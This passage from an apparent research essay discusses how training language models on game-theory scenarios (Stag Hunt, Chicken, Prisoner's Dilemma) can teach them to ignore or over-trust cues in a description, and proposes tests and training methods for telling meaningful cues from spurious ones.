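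At r = 0.5, the word is random, both probabilities are 0.55, and the best policy is always Stag. At r = 0.6, the word is informative, but a rival still plays Stag 52% of the time, so always choosing Stag is still best. Hare is the better choice against rivals only when r is above two thirds. At r = 0.9, a rival plays Stag 43% of the time, and choosing Hare gains 0.14 points. A slight correlation in the training data may therefore teach the model nothing about a cue that the designer wanted to keep.

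A perfectly reliable cue causes a different problem, because the model never learns that it can be false. *GT-HarmBench* told each player in Chicken that the other intended to swerve. Many models went straight, which is the best response to someone who swerves. But both sides had received the same message, so it was false whenever both went straight, and the share of games ending in a crash rose from 6% to 26%. When the prompt described a binding contract to swerve, the share rose to 38%.

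Promises in training should predict behaviour about as often as they do where the designer plans to use the model. Their reliability should also depend on who makes them, since an opponent who gains from being seen as a friend has a reason to claim to be one.

#### Testing both kinds of response

A selective model should respond to some changes in a description and ignore others, so a single consistency score cannot test it. The table gives examples for a model that maximizes its own points unless the prompt sets another goal.

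| Game | Change in the description | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | New labels or order | Same action, under its new name |
| Stag Hunt | Chance that the partner plays Stag rises from 0.4 to 0.7 | Hare becomes Stag |
| Stag Hunt | The same chance rises from 0.6 to 0.8 | Stag both times |
| One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Chance that the partner cooperates rises from 0.4 to 0.7 | Defect both times |
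| One-shot Prisoner's Dilemma | Goal changes from own points to joint total | Defect becomes Cooperate |

A model that had learned the shortcut "cooperate with friends" would pass the second test and fail the fourth. Consistency training tends to suppress helpful cues along with misleading ones, so it risks producing a model that ignores every story and would fail the second test but pass the fourth.

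### Can a designer list the meaningful cues?

Designers can't list every meaningful cue in advance. They may think of friends, fines and bystanders but forget that a game takes place on a religious holiday, or that the partner is a child. If the generator randomizes a forgotten cue, the model learns to ignore it, and the mistake may not show up until someone uses the model in a situation where the cue matters. VALIGN gives some reason for concern, because even a small set of changes meant to preserve the facts included one that could matter in triage.

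The designer could instead list only the cues that are clearly meaningless, such as arbitrary labels, listing order and number notation, and randomize those. This list is much shorter, and it is easy to check whether each item belongs on it. However, the model would keep its associations from pretraining with everything else. For example, the stories about friends and executives that changed GPT-4's choices would keep some of their influence, including in games where they should have none.

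A second reply is to train the model with people, or with varied models that see the same description. Any cue that affects these partners' behaviour will then also affect the reward, whether or not the designer has thought of it. This works for beliefs about partners but not for bystanders, who make no moves and don't affect the reward unless someone includes them in it. What the model learns also depends on its training partners, and the opposite effects of "Wall Street" in different experiments suggest that lessons from one group may not hold for another.

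The designer can also make the story redundant by stating the relevant facts directly, for example "the other player chooses Stag 70% of the time; no one else is affected; maximize your own points". The designer can then safely randomize the rest of the story. Real users rarely provide such a statement, so the model also needs training games where it has to infer these facts from the story. The model can tell from the explicit statement when it may disregard the rest of the story.

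The model could show the inference by writing down, before it chooses, what it expects the partner to do, who else the choice affects and what its user wants. A designer could then compare these statements across framings. If two labels lead to the same stated beliefs but different actions, the label is a spurious cue. If a story changes the stated belief about the partner, the designer can check that belief against what partners do, and may discover a meaningful cue missing from the list. This method depends on the model choosing for the reasons it writes down. Training would have to encourage this by rewarding accurate predictions as well as good choices.
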